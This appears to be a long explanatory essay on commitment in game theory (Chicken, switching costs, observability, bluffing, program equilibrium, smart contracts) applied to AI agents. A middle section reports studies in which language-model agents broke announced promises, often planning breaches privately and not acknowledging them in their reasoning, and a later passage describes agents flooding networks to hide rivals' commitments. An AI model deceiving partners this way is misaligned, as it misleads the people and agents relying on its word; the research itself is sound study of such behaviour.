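The players must also see each other's announcements in time. Calcagno and colleagues point out that in their model, where revising is free but chances to revise arrive at random, preparations have no force if the other player can't see them. Stock exchanges such as Nasdaq and Euronext are a real-world example of this setting, since traders can post and withdraw visible orders for half an hour before the market opens. When the players' payoffs in the model mirror each other, the one with *fewer* chances to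 revise gets its preferred outcome, because its current plan is more likely to be its last. Speed can therefore help an agent when commitments are irrevocable, hurt it when it may run out of chances to revise, and make no difference when the cost of breaking a commitment rises smoothly.

The requirement that players know each other's payoffs may be the hardest to meet. In the Chicken example, player 2 yields because both players know that a crash is worse for player 2. Suppose player 2 wrongly believed that a crash would give player 1 minus 2. Player 2 would then expect player 1 to yield at any time up to 3, and would stand firm past time 2. Player 1 would also stand firm, expecting player 2 to yield by time 2, and they would crash. Each player also has reason to mislead the other about its payoffs by exaggerating how little it minds a crash. Caruana and Einav leave incomplete information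 to future work.

### Where the order of moves matters again

If a crash gave both players zero, each would gain 1 by backing down, and neither would be willing to back down from time 1 onward. Whoever had the last turn before time 1 would have to yield, because the other would no longer do so. The order of moves would again decide the game, however fast the turns were. Economists usually treat exact symmetry as a rare exception, but two copies of one program working for similar owners might come close to it.

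Timing can stop mattering even when the players are nearly symmetric, if the turns are short enough. If the payoff from a crash were 0 for player 1 and −0.01 for player 2, their critical points would fall at times 1 and 1.01, and player 1 would win as long as both had turns in between. The more alike the players are, the more often they must be able to act for timing not to matter.

If both players always choose at the same instant, they may randomise, and there are several equilibria, according to the 2005 draft. The draft argues, without a full proof, that slightly irregular timing removes the extra equilibria. The timing would usually be irregular enough for agents communicating over a network.

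With three or more players, the theorem does not hold in general. Suppose players 1 and 2 would both want to respond to a move by player 3, who would welcome player 1's response but not player 2's. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on who has the next turn, however short the turns are. The theorem still holds for two-player games with more than two actions, although these can become complicated. Caruana and Einav found games with five actions per player and 150 stages.

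Some games with many players don't have this problem. In *Multilateral Bargaining with Concession Costs* (Caruana, Einav and Quint, 2004), any number of players divide a pie before a deadline, and changing a demand costs more as the deadline approaches. They agree immediately, and the division doesn't depend on the order in which they make demands. Players with higher concession costs get larger shares because they can credibly commit to a demand earlier.

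### Tiny costs and very short periods

In Caruana and Einav's model, switching costs eventually become enormous. In Lipman and Wang's (2000) *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games*, they stay tiny but bind because the players move quickly. Two players repeat the same game for a fixed total time. In each period they choose actions simultaneously and receive payoffs, and a player who changes action pays a small fixed cost.

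Suppose a player can earn an extra €1 an hour by changing its action, and the change costs one cent. If players can change only once an hour, the change is worth making even in the last hour. If they can change every second, nobody makes the change in the last 36 seconds, because it would earn less than it costs. With faster moves, even this small cost commits players to their current actions near the end.

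In an earlier version, Lipman and Wang describe every combination of actions as frozen near the end of the game, with some freezing sooner than others. Players push towards frozen combinations that they like. This can determine what happens from the first period on, even though the freeze lasts only moments.

In one coordination game, both players get 4 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 1. When their choices differ, the player on B gains 3 per unit of time by switching to A, while the player on A gains only 2 by switching to B. Late in the game, there is therefore a stretch in which only the switch to A is worth its cost, so any mismatch ends with both players on A. A player who knows this will not leave A shortly before that stretch either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Both players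 choose A in every period, and this is the only equilibrium outcome as long as a switch costs more than two periods' worth of the payoff unit.

The argument requires the better outcome to also be the less risky one. In the stag hunt described earlier, a lone stag hunter loses heavily, so if the hunters choose differently, both end up hunting hare. Lipman and Wang's theorem then leaves two equilibria, one in which the hunters always hunt stag and one in which they always hunt hare. With Caruana and Einav's rising switching costs and alternating turns, both would end up hunting stag, because either could switch to it early and the other would follow.

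When the players disagree about which outcome is best, the prediction is sharper. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to do the same thing, but each prefers a different thing. If they match on player 1's favourite, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 2. If they match on player 2's favourite, they get 1 and 6 respectively, and if they don't match, they get nothing. Lipman and Wang call what a player gains by giving in its incentive to blink. It is 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, so player 1 gets its favourite in every period. Chicken satisfies the conditions of the same theorem once the options are relabelled. In a repeated version of the asymmetric game above, player 2 would again give in throughout.

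In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small switching cost can make cooperation possible where the usual theory predicts none. In one example, each period both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer gets 4 and its victim 0. Cheating a cooperative partner therefore gains 1, and punishing a cheat by betraying it gains 2. Whenever there is enough time left for cheating to recover the switching cost, there is also enough for punishment to do so, so the threat to punish is credible and the players can cooperate to the end. Betraying each other throughout is also an equilibrium. If the payoff for mutual betrayal is 0.5 instead of 2, punishing gains only 0.5. There is then a time when cheating gains more than the switching cost and punishment doesn't, and cooperation unravels back to the first period.

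Small frictions can also support more elaborate threats. In one example, player 2 gets 10 in every period, although it would get only 4 by committing to a single action. Player 2 threatens to play an action that hurts both players until player 1 gives way, and then to switch back. In a second example, with one of player 1's payoffs changed, the same threat works only near the end. Caruana and Einav point out that predictions like these can change with the exact spacing of the periods, however short the periods are. So frequent play alone doesn't make timing irrelevant.

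### Why the jump comes from speed

A tiny switching cost can overturn the standard predictions, but *Switching costs in infinitely repeated games* (Lipman and Wang, 2009) finds no sharp break between no cost and almost no cost. The effect depends on the switching cost divided by one period's payoff. If the length of a period stays fixed and the cost falls towards zero, that ratio falls too, and the usual predictions return. An agent that begins to act a thousand times as often would need its switching cost to fall a thousandfold to remain as flexible as before.

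When the switching cost stays fixed and the periods shrink to zero, the limiting game can have different outcomes from games with very short periods. In one coordination game, the only outcome is the best one, worth 4 to each player, however short the periods are. In the limiting game, a gain that lasts for any finite number of periods counts for nothing, while a switch still costs something, so each player's payoff can be anything from about 1 to 4. A model that treats very fast agents as if they acted in continuous time could therefore predict outcomes that no real agents, however fast, would reach.

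These sharp predictions also depend on the game having an end. When play continues indefinitely, a switching cost that is large compared with one period's payoff tends to widen the range of possible outcomes. Consider a game that pays both players 3 for matching on one action, 1 for matching on the other, and nothing otherwise. Without switching costs, a player can guarantee itself an average of 0.75 by randomising between the two actions. Randomising requires frequent changes of action, so large switching costs can remove this protection and let the player's equilibrium payoff fall as low as zero.

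## What changes when a commitment can be checked

The house buyer's bet works only if the seller can see it. In most of the models so far, the follower sees exactly what the leader has done, at no cost. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) still let the leader move first but made the follower's view of the move slightly unreliable, and found that the leader's advantage disappeared.

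### A follower who can misread the leader

His example resembles a duopoly in which each firm can choose only two outputs. The leader either pushes, by choosing a market leader's large output, or holds back. The follower either gives way or resists. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower gives way | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pushes** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

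If the firms choose simultaneously, the leader does better by holding back, whatever the follower does, so the follower resists and both get 4. If the leader pushes first and the follower sees it, the follower gives way, because that earns it 2 rather than the 1 it would get by resisting, and the leader gets 5.

Suppose the follower misreads the leader's action 1% of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader has pushed, it gives way whatever it sees, because it attributes any contrary sign to error. The leader could then hold back and collect 6, so pushing with certainty is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, the leader holds back and the follower resists whatever it sees. The same argument applies when the error rate is one in a billion.

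In Chicken, errors have a different effect: the first mover can still win but is no longer sure to. When the drivers choose simultaneously, it is an equilibrium for either one to stand firm while the other yields. Both equilibria survive any amount of error in what the second mover sees. If both drivers expect the first mover to yield, the second mover treats an apparently missing steering wheel as a misreading and drives on. The first mover knows this, and so keeps the wheel and yields.

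### An equilibrium close to leadership

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied to Bagwell in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that his claim depends on ruling out randomisation. His game always has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to that of full leadership when the observation error is small.

At a 1% error rate, the leader in this equilibrium pushes 99% of the time. The follower gives way if it sees a push, and still gives way 49% of the time if it sees the leader hold back. The follower is willing to randomise in the second case because what it saw is equally likely to be a misread push (99% × 1%) or a leader who really held back (1% × 99%), so either response earns it 2.5 on average. The leader is willing to randomise because the follower resists about half the time when the leader holds back. At an error rate of e, the leader earns 5 − e/(1 − 2e) and the follower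 earns 2 + e.

| Error rate | Leader pushes | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5 | 2 |
| 1% | 99% | 4.99 | 2.01 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.88 | 2.10 |
| 25% | 75% | 4.50 | 2.25 |

In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) used game-solving software to confirm that this equilibrium exists when the follower reads the leader correctly at least 75% of the time. At 99% accuracy he also found Bagwell's equilibrium, in which both firms get 4, and a third in which the leader pushes only 1% of the time and earns 4.01.

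A leader gains almost nothing by cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million, because the good equilibrium was already worth 4.99 and the bad ones remain. Only an error rate of zero removes, by logic alone, the expectation that leaders hold back. A follower who sees a push then knows that the leader has pushed and that resisting would lose it 1, so it can't credibly plan to resist. With any error at all, the follower can blame the sighting on a mistake, and the expectation can sustain itself.

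Students in Berlin often pushed even when verification was imperfect. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had 20 leaders play a similar game for five rounds, meeting a new follower each time. The number of leaders who pushed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last with a 1% error, and from 7 to 14 with a 10% error. With no error, only 14 pushed in the last round, which Huck and Müller attributed partly to boredom.

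Learning doesn't always lead to this result. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) modelled populations of players who copy successful strategies or respond to what others are doing, and who occasionally experiment. As experiments become rare, the population ends up without leadership if it has more members than one divided by the error rate, which is 100 players at a 1% error rate and a million at one in a million. For smaller populations, their results are inconclusive. Better verification may therefore matter for large populations of learning agents even though it hardly changes the payoffs. Leadership always emerged only in a model of an infinite population whose members respond directly to the current state of play, which they considered somewhat unrealistic.

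*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that, with more than two players, small errors in observing commitments generally leave at least one of the error-free outcomes approximately intact, though not necessarily the one a given leader prefers.

### When looking costs something

A follower may also be able to see the leader's move perfectly, but only at a cost. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests such as two pressure groups spending money to win a favourable law. In their model, if looking costs the second group anything, it never looks, and the first group gains nothing by moving first.

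The same thing happens in the duopoly where the price is 1 minus total output. Suppose the follower looks with probability p, and produces y if it doesn't look. A leader that produces x then expects to earn

p·x(1 − x)/2 + (1 − p)·x(1 − x − y).

Whatever p and y are, this expression has a single peak, so the leader has one best output. A follower that knows the game can calculate that output and has no reason to pay to see it. The leader knows that the follower won't look, so it chooses as if both were moving simultaneously, and both produce 1/3. Although the follower never pays the fee, the fee raises its profit from 1/16 to 1/9 and lowers the leader's from 1/8 to 1/9.

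Morgan and Várdy prove that the result also holds when each side chooses whether to act early or late. In that version, a player sees for free whether its rival has already acted but must pay to learn what the rival did. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) extends the result to firms that compete on price with differentiated products.

The leader keeps its advantage when the follower can't be sure of the leader's move in advance. One way to create this uncertainty is to randomise, which is possible when players have only a few options. In Bagwell's example, suppose that looking is accurate but costs 0.01. There is an equilibrium in which the leader pushes 99% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and gives way without looking the other half. The 1% chance that the leader has held back is just enough to make looking worth the 0.01, and the leader earns the full 5. In the duopoly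 the leader can't randomise in equilibrium, because one output is always strictly better for it than the rest.

Luck can have the same effect. Morgan and Várdy contrast the lobbying contest with a long-jump competition, where the second jumper sees how far the first one jumped, not how hard they tried. Even a jumper who knows how hard the other tried learns something from the distance, because distance also depends on luck. So if looking is easy enough, the second jumper looks, and the first keeps the full advantage of moving first.

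Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that in practice there is almost always some doubt about whether the other side is rational or what it wants, and that even a little such doubt makes checking its move worthwhile. *The Fragility of Commitment* partly supports them, since the leader's advantage returns when players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that the advantage can also survive when the follower chooses how precisely to observe the leader, at a cost.

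This is a good reason to expect companies to check each other's commitments. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of two agents that run the same model, with similar instructions, for owners with similar goals. Each might predict the other so well that it never checks the proof.

### Refusing to look

When a leader gains from having its move observed, the follower may do better if it can't observe that move. In Bagwell's example, the follower's payoff is 4 instead of 2 if the leader knows that the follower can't observe its move.

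In an example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, a follower can defeat a leader's push without being completely blind to it. Each player gets 6 if neither leads. If the leader's push succeeds, the leader gets 7 and the follower gets 2. The follower sees the leader's move with probability p, and the leader knows p but not whether the follower has looked. If neither player randomises, the push succeeds when p is at least 3/4, even against a follower that hasn't looked, because that follower expects a push. The push fails when p is 2/3 or less. A follower that could visibly lower p from 3/4 to 2/3 would therefore raise its payoff from 2 to 6.

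A follower can refuse to read the proof of a commitment, but refusing protects the follower only if the leader learns of it before committing. If the house buyer has already made the bet, and the seller ignores it and holds out for $19,000, there is no sale. A buyer who knew beforehand that the seller would never look at the bet wouldn't have made it, because it would have been pointless.

The refusal also has to be believable, because a follower that has convinced the leader it won't look still gains by looking in secret. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's comparison, seeing more can only help the follower when the leader's beliefs are held fixed, and the follower is hurt by the leader knowing that it can see. So the follower also needs a way to prove that it cannot receive the leader's message. A program with no input for such messages might be able to prove this, but a person would find it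 hard.

A follower can go further and fix its own action without looking at the leader's, perhaps even before thinking about what the leader might do. This also removes the leader's gain from committing, but in Chicken it makes the follower a second leader, and the two may crash.

### Bluffing

Without verification, a player can pretend to be committed. The standard analysis is *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul. Two players divide a pie, and each has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational player copies a stubborn one, because a player who admits to being flexible gets the worse share. Both sides then hold out, each hoping the other will give in first.

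Suppose that player 1 demands a share a, player 2 demands b, and the two demands add up to more than 1. Player 2 can give in now and get 1 − a. If it waits, delay costs it r(1 − a) per unit of time, where r is its discount rate, the rate at which the pie loses value for it. In return it gains a + b − 1 if player 1 gives in. Player 2 is willing to wait or to give in only if these balance, which requires player 1 to give in at the rate

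r(1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

The same formula, with the roles reversed, gives player 2's rate. Each player's rate keeps the *other* one willing to wait.

Suppose two purchasing agents each demand 0.6 of the pie, lose 10% of its value per day of delay, and have a 1% chance of being stubborn. Each gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 per day, so on average one of them gives in after about two and a half days. After 23 days only stubborn agents are still holding out. A rational agent expects 0.4, the same as if it had given in at the start, so the delay destroys a fifth of the pie on average. Making offers faster doesn't prevent this. Abreu and Gul show that once offers are frequent enough, the delay depends on the demands and the discount rates, not on who can make offers or when.

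A reputation for stubbornness is valuable. If agent 1 has a 10% chance of being stubborn and agent 2 still has a 1% chance, agent 2 gives in immediately 90% of the time. Agent 1's expected payoff is then 0.58, and agent 2's is still 0.4.

When commitments can be verified, a flexible agent can no longer pass for a stubborn one. If two flexible agents recognise each other and split the pie equally, each gets 0.5 without delay. A flexible agent that meets a truly stubborn one gives in immediately and gets 0.4. Nearly everyone gains, as long as nobody can become stubborn on purpose.

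If an agent makes itself stubborn and proves it, its share against a flexible opponent rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If both agents do this, they never agree. Suppose committing in this way costs nothing and each agent has one chance to do it before they talk. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits with probability 2d − 1, where d is the share a committed agent demands, and has an expected payoff of 2d(1 − d). With many chances to commit, the calculation is the same as for the race in Chicken, and each agent's expected payoff falls to 1 − d.

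| | Both demand 0.6 | Both demand 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bluffing, nobody can check** | 0.40 each, deal after about 2.5 days | 0.10 each, deal after about 40 days |
| **Provable commitment, one chance** | 0.48 each, no deal in 4% of cases | 0.18 each, no deal in 64% |
| **Provable commitment, many chances** | 0.40 each, no deal in 20% | 0.10 each, no deal in 80% |

With many chances to commit, agents with provable commitments end up with exactly as much as they got by bluffing. They lose the rest of the possible gains because some deals never happen, while bluffers almost always reach a deal eventually but lose the rest to delay.

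### Promises that nothing enforces

Language models make many promises that nobody can check or enforce. In one-shot games with two options, Shi and colleagues found that models departed from their assigned announcements in more than 70% of the cases where doing so was profitable. This rate hardly changed with the number of players. When the models broke a promise, their written reasoning usually did not acknowledge it.

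In a second study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 (all since superseded) into groups of five for ten rounds of the same six games. Each agent wrote a private plan, chose its own public announcement and then acted. The share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6% and depended as much on the game as on the model. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, where each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but only 15.3% in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever tries least. In the cases with the most broken announcements, agents had already written more than 90% of the breaches into their private plans.

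Some models became more reliable with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game and only 6% in the second, though the rate later settled between 12% and 28%. In the public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pot, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke at least 97% of their announcements at first and 10% or less later. But GPT-5.2 became less reliable in a game where one player must volunteer to bear a cost, breaking 10% of its announcements at first and more than 30% later.

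Agents can break a promise without acting selfishly. The Llama agents in the restaurant game almost always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 each instead of the 2.00 that self-interested diners would get. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as meaningless. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

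Unenforced messages can still make play more stable. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models play four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before every round. One of the games, Snowdrift, ranks its payoffs in the same order as Chicken. The agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages made play more stable in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less stable in five.

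The agents' odd behaviour without messages could explain much of this. Two of the four models switched actions almost every round. In Snowdrift, nearly all pairs of Qwen agents did so throughout, and most of those pairs switched together, both yielding in one round and both standing firm in the next. With messages, agents settled more often on the cooperative action and earned more. Theory allows for such an effect in Chicken, where messages could help the players settle on one of the two equilibria without crashes. It doesn't explain the similar drop in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal earns more whatever the other player says. The effect may come more from how these models process text than from strategy, and larger models may not show it.

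### What an agent can prove about itself

Present techniques can establish much about an agent's surroundings. Some processors can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, so another party can check that the code it inspected is the code now running. When a program holds a deposit, another party can check that the money is there and what will release it. A filter like the Airlock can keep an agent's actions within formal rules. Each of these depends on something that could fail, such as the chip or the formal wording of the rule, so the error rate is small but not zero.

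Verifying which language model is running and what limits it has doesn't show what it will choose within those limits or how it will act in a situation it hasn't met. Tests can't prove this either. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the game where payoffs depend on the group's lowest effort, but broke 61.9% of them in the volunteering game, so anyone who had tested it only on the first game would have trusted it too much in the second.

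An agent can therefore prove that it will stay within certain bounds more easily than it can prove what it will do. Whether this helps depends on which bounds it can prove. Bizzotto and colleagues give an example with two firms in which the leader can either bind itself to an output between 1/8 and 1/3 or restrict itself to outputs outside that range. If it chooses the second option, the follower may expect it to produce only 1/8 and respond with a large output, against which 1/8 is the leader's best remaining choice. To avoid this, the leader binds itself to the first range and produces 1/3. It earns about 0.08, compared with 0.12 if it had no way to commit. There is also an equilibrium in which it earns 0.12, but nothing guarantees that the firms will reach it. When an agent can prove only a few things about itself, others may draw the wrong conclusion if it declines to prove them.

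Checking commitments also has a logical limit. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* shows that decision rules can't be completely observable if players may adopt every logically possible rule. Suppose one agent's rule is to do whatever the other does, and the other's rule is to do the opposite. No pair of actions satisfies both rules, so the agents can't both see and follow them. Models of agents that can read each other's programs, such as those in DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, have to restrict the rules or specify what happens when they clash.

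The owner may find it hardest to prove that they will not go around the agent. The house buyer's bet covered this because it penalised the buyer for overpaying by any route. A deposit that the owner forfeits for exceeding a spending limit is closer to that bet than a lock on the software is, but it works only if somebody can detect a purchase over the limit.

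## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

Most of the commitments described so far fix a player's action, whereas a conditional commitment makes the action depend on what the other side does or has committed to. Dafoe and colleagues describe a driver in heavy traffic who will make room for another car only if that car commits to moving along instead of staying in the lane. The working paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* observes that legal contracts have the same structure, because each party's promise to perform depends on the other's. Conditions like these might remove the reason to commit first, since a player who can specify a response to every possible commitment loses little by not knowing which one it will face.

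### Why the condition matters

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect of making a commitment conditional on the other side's. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1.

If one player visibly commits to cooperating, the other gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects. If the first commits to defecting, the other defects too. So no unconditional commitment by one player can produce mutual cooperation, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out. But if the first player commits to copying the other's move, the other gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

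This works when one side commits and the other responds. If both commit to copying each other, their rules don't determine what they will do, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the first formal study of conditional commitments was a 1971 book by Howard, which let only one player at a time attach a condition.

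### Programs that compare their texts

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how both players can make their commitments conditional on each other's at the same time. Each player submits a program to choose its action, and each program can read the other's text. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

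If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The circularity disappears because the program only compares two files and never has to work out what the other program will do.

The method extends to other games. A player's threat point is the highest payoff it can secure when the other player tries to minimise that payoff. It is 0 in this Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Chicken, where a driver can still yield to someone who stands firm. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, provided the players can reach it by choosing their actions independently, with randomisation allowed. The program lists each player's part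 in the agreed outcome and a punishment for each player. If the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to its threat point.

Economists call such results folk theorems. The best-known ones concern repeated games, where players cooperate because they fear later punishment, but these results need only a single play. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a version for two players that doesn't rely on comparing computer code. In one game with simple commitment devices, the players can reach every feasible outcome that gives both at least their threat points, and committing is voluntary.

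A sustainable outcome can still be bad for some people. The working paper gives the example of sellers who publicly promise to match any competitor's price. A seller who cuts its price then wins no customers, so the monopoly price becomes every seller's best choice, and the sellers gain at their customers' expense.

### Why two copies of DupocBot cooperate

Tennenholtz's program defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if the only difference is an extra space. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria that rely on such programs very brittle. Two companies that independently wrote programs with the same cooperative policy would defect against each other.

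DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", responds to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof system proves only true statements, so the other program cooperates whenever DupocBot does, and nobody can exploit DupocBot. If the other program always defects, no such proof exists, so DupocBot defects.

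When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. One might expect both searches to fail, but both succeed. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The argument has three steps:

- If a short enough proof of P exists, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone who reads the code can see this, so the proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
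- A result from mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, applies to any statement of which a proof system can prove this. It implies that the system can then prove the statement itself. (Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give a compact account.)
- So a proof of P exists, and if the maximum length is large enough, both copies find it and cooperate.

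In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell proved this for searches of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, gives a computer-checked proof of the same result.

The wording of the condition matters a great deal. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged, even though its rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's. Duclaux and colleagues also show that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because no program can exploit it.

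A program can also choose its move by running the other program. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) proposes a program that occasionally cooperates outright and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it. The outright cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it happens 5% of the time, a program that always defects gets 3 in one play out of twenty and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.15, while a program that cooperates gets about 2.

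### Chicken with programs

The following calculations, which are not published results, apply these ideas to the earlier game of Chicken, where L is the loss in a crash. In them, a program called Matcher yields to an exact copy of itself and stands firm against everything else.

| | Matcher | Always firm | Always yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matcher** | 3, 3 | −L, −L | 4, 1 |
| **Always firm** | −L, −L | −L, −L | 4, 1 |
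| **Always yield** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If both drivers submit Matcher, they are in equilibrium and get 3 each, an outcome that ordinary Chicken can't sustain. Matcher never does worse than Always firm, and it does better against another Matcher, so a driver who thinks the other might submit Matcher has no reason to submit Always firm. Once both drivers rule out Always firm, Matcher is better than Always yield whatever the other submits. With this small menu, careful reasoning therefore leads both drivers to submit Matcher, and neither gains by committing to stand firm.

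Always firm against Always yield is still an equilibrium here, with payoffs of 4 and 1, even though this is the strongest case for thinking that conditional commitments remove the need to race. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in which players don't randomise survives when they choose programs instead of actions, because each can submit a program that ignores the other player's.

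The menu also leaves out programs that propose unequal deals. Tennenholtz's construction allows a text in which driver 1 stands firm and driver 2 yields, with standing firm as the punishment for submitting anything else. If both drivers submit it, driver 1 gets 4 and driver 2 gets 1. Driver 2 can write a mirror-image text that reserves the 4 for driver 2. If each submits its own text, the texts don't match and the drivers crash. If one submits its own text and the other submits Always yield, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both submit Always yield, they get 3 each. The choice between texts therefore has the same payoffs as ordinary Chicken, and drivers who randomise crash just as often as before.

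There are also many deals in between. If one driver always yields and the other stands firm half the time, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3.5, and programs can sustain that too. The folk theorem shows that all of these deals are possible, but doesn't show which one the drivers should expect.

Punishment is also more dangerous in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that punishes by defecting also protects itself, but in Chicken a Matcher that punishes by standing firm may crash. The Matcher could instead stand firm only some of the time. To deter a driver who would otherwise get 3, it must stand firm with a probability of at least 1/(4 + L), which is 25% at L = 0 and about 8% at L = 8. This makes crashes with Always firm rarer, but Always firm gets up to 3 against this milder Matcher and still gets 4 from drivers who always yield. Reducing the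 damage from a clash also makes standing firm more attractive.

### When one side submits first

In Tennenholtz's model, both players submit their programs before either program runs, and neither can see the other's program while choosing its own. In practice, players usually commit one after the other. On a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, players can publish smart contracts, which are programs that carry out their terms automatically. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) shows that if only one player can publish such a contract before the game, that player acts as a Stackelberg leader. If both can publish and one goes first, the outcome is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits in advance to how it will respond to each of the follower's possible actions.

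In Chicken, the first driver to publish a contract commits to standing firm whatever any later contract contains. The second driver can still publish Matcher, but doing so would only cause a crash, so the second driver yields. The drivers are therefore racing again, now to publish first.

In other games, leading is more valuable when the leader can make its commitment conditional. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader that commits unconditionally gets 0. If it instead promises to cooperate when the follower does and to defect otherwise, both players can get 2. The leader can do even better by promising to cooperate only slightly more than a third of the time when the follower cooperates, and to defect whenever the follower defects. The follower then averages just above 0 by cooperating, compared with 0 by defecting. It therefore cooperates, and the leader averages almost 2.67.

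The gain from moving first is even larger in the duopoly where the price is 1 minus total output. The leader can commit to producing 1/2 if the follower produces almost nothing, and otherwise to producing 1, which drives the price to zero. The follower can't profit by refusing, so the leader earns close to the monopoly profit of 1/4. Each firm earns 1/9 when they choose simultaneously, so the leader gains almost 5/36 by moving first, almost ten times the 1/72 that an unconditional leader gains.

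The first player to commit can also use a contract to punish others for their commitments. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) gives an example with several vendors and a buyer. Vendor 1's contract sets its price to 0 if any other vendor commits to a price other than 1. If the other vendors keep their prices at 1 and the buyer agrees to buy from vendor 1 for a side payment of 1, vendor 1 sells the product at a price of 0. The other vendors have no reason to undercut, and vendor 1 collects the side payment. This arrangement is an equilibrium only with contracts.

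The paper calls a game Stackelberg resilient if contracts, published in any order, lead only to payoffs already available in an equilibrium of the original game. The duopoly and the Prisoner's Dilemma are not resilient. Chicken is, because the first driver to publish always gets 4 and the other gets 1, as in an equilibrium of the original game.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), Sun, Stephenson and colleagues expect AI agents to compete for the leader's position if systems like these come into use. An agent might flood the network so that nobody sees its competitors' commitments in time. Whoever decides the order of transactions has an even better position, because they can read others' commitments and insert their own just before or after them. This is already a large business on blockchains. Most of the researchers worked at blockchain organisations, which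 gives them direct knowledge of the problem and perhaps an interest in the cryptographic remedies they recommend.

Players could make their commitments simultaneous again by submitting sealed programs and opening them together. Both would have to agree to this before either had published anything binding, and they would have to trust the sealing process. A player that can publish a binding contract sooner than the other has little reason to agree.

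### When the other program is hard to read

DupocBot needs the other program's complete text, but the text is not always enough to predict what the program will do. Lin and colleagues point out that no general method can make this prediction for every program, and that one neural network can infer little from the millions of numbers in another.

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that each see only a signal about the other. They prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing the signal, the only outcomes without randomising are the equilibria of the ordinary game. In Chicken, this would leave the two outcomes in which one driver gets 4 and the other 1, and rule out the one in which both get 3.

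To study the cases in between, they took eight small programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and worked out what each does against every other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then varied transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. Caution is the minimum probability a program must assign to the other being one it would cooperate with before it cooperates. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread.

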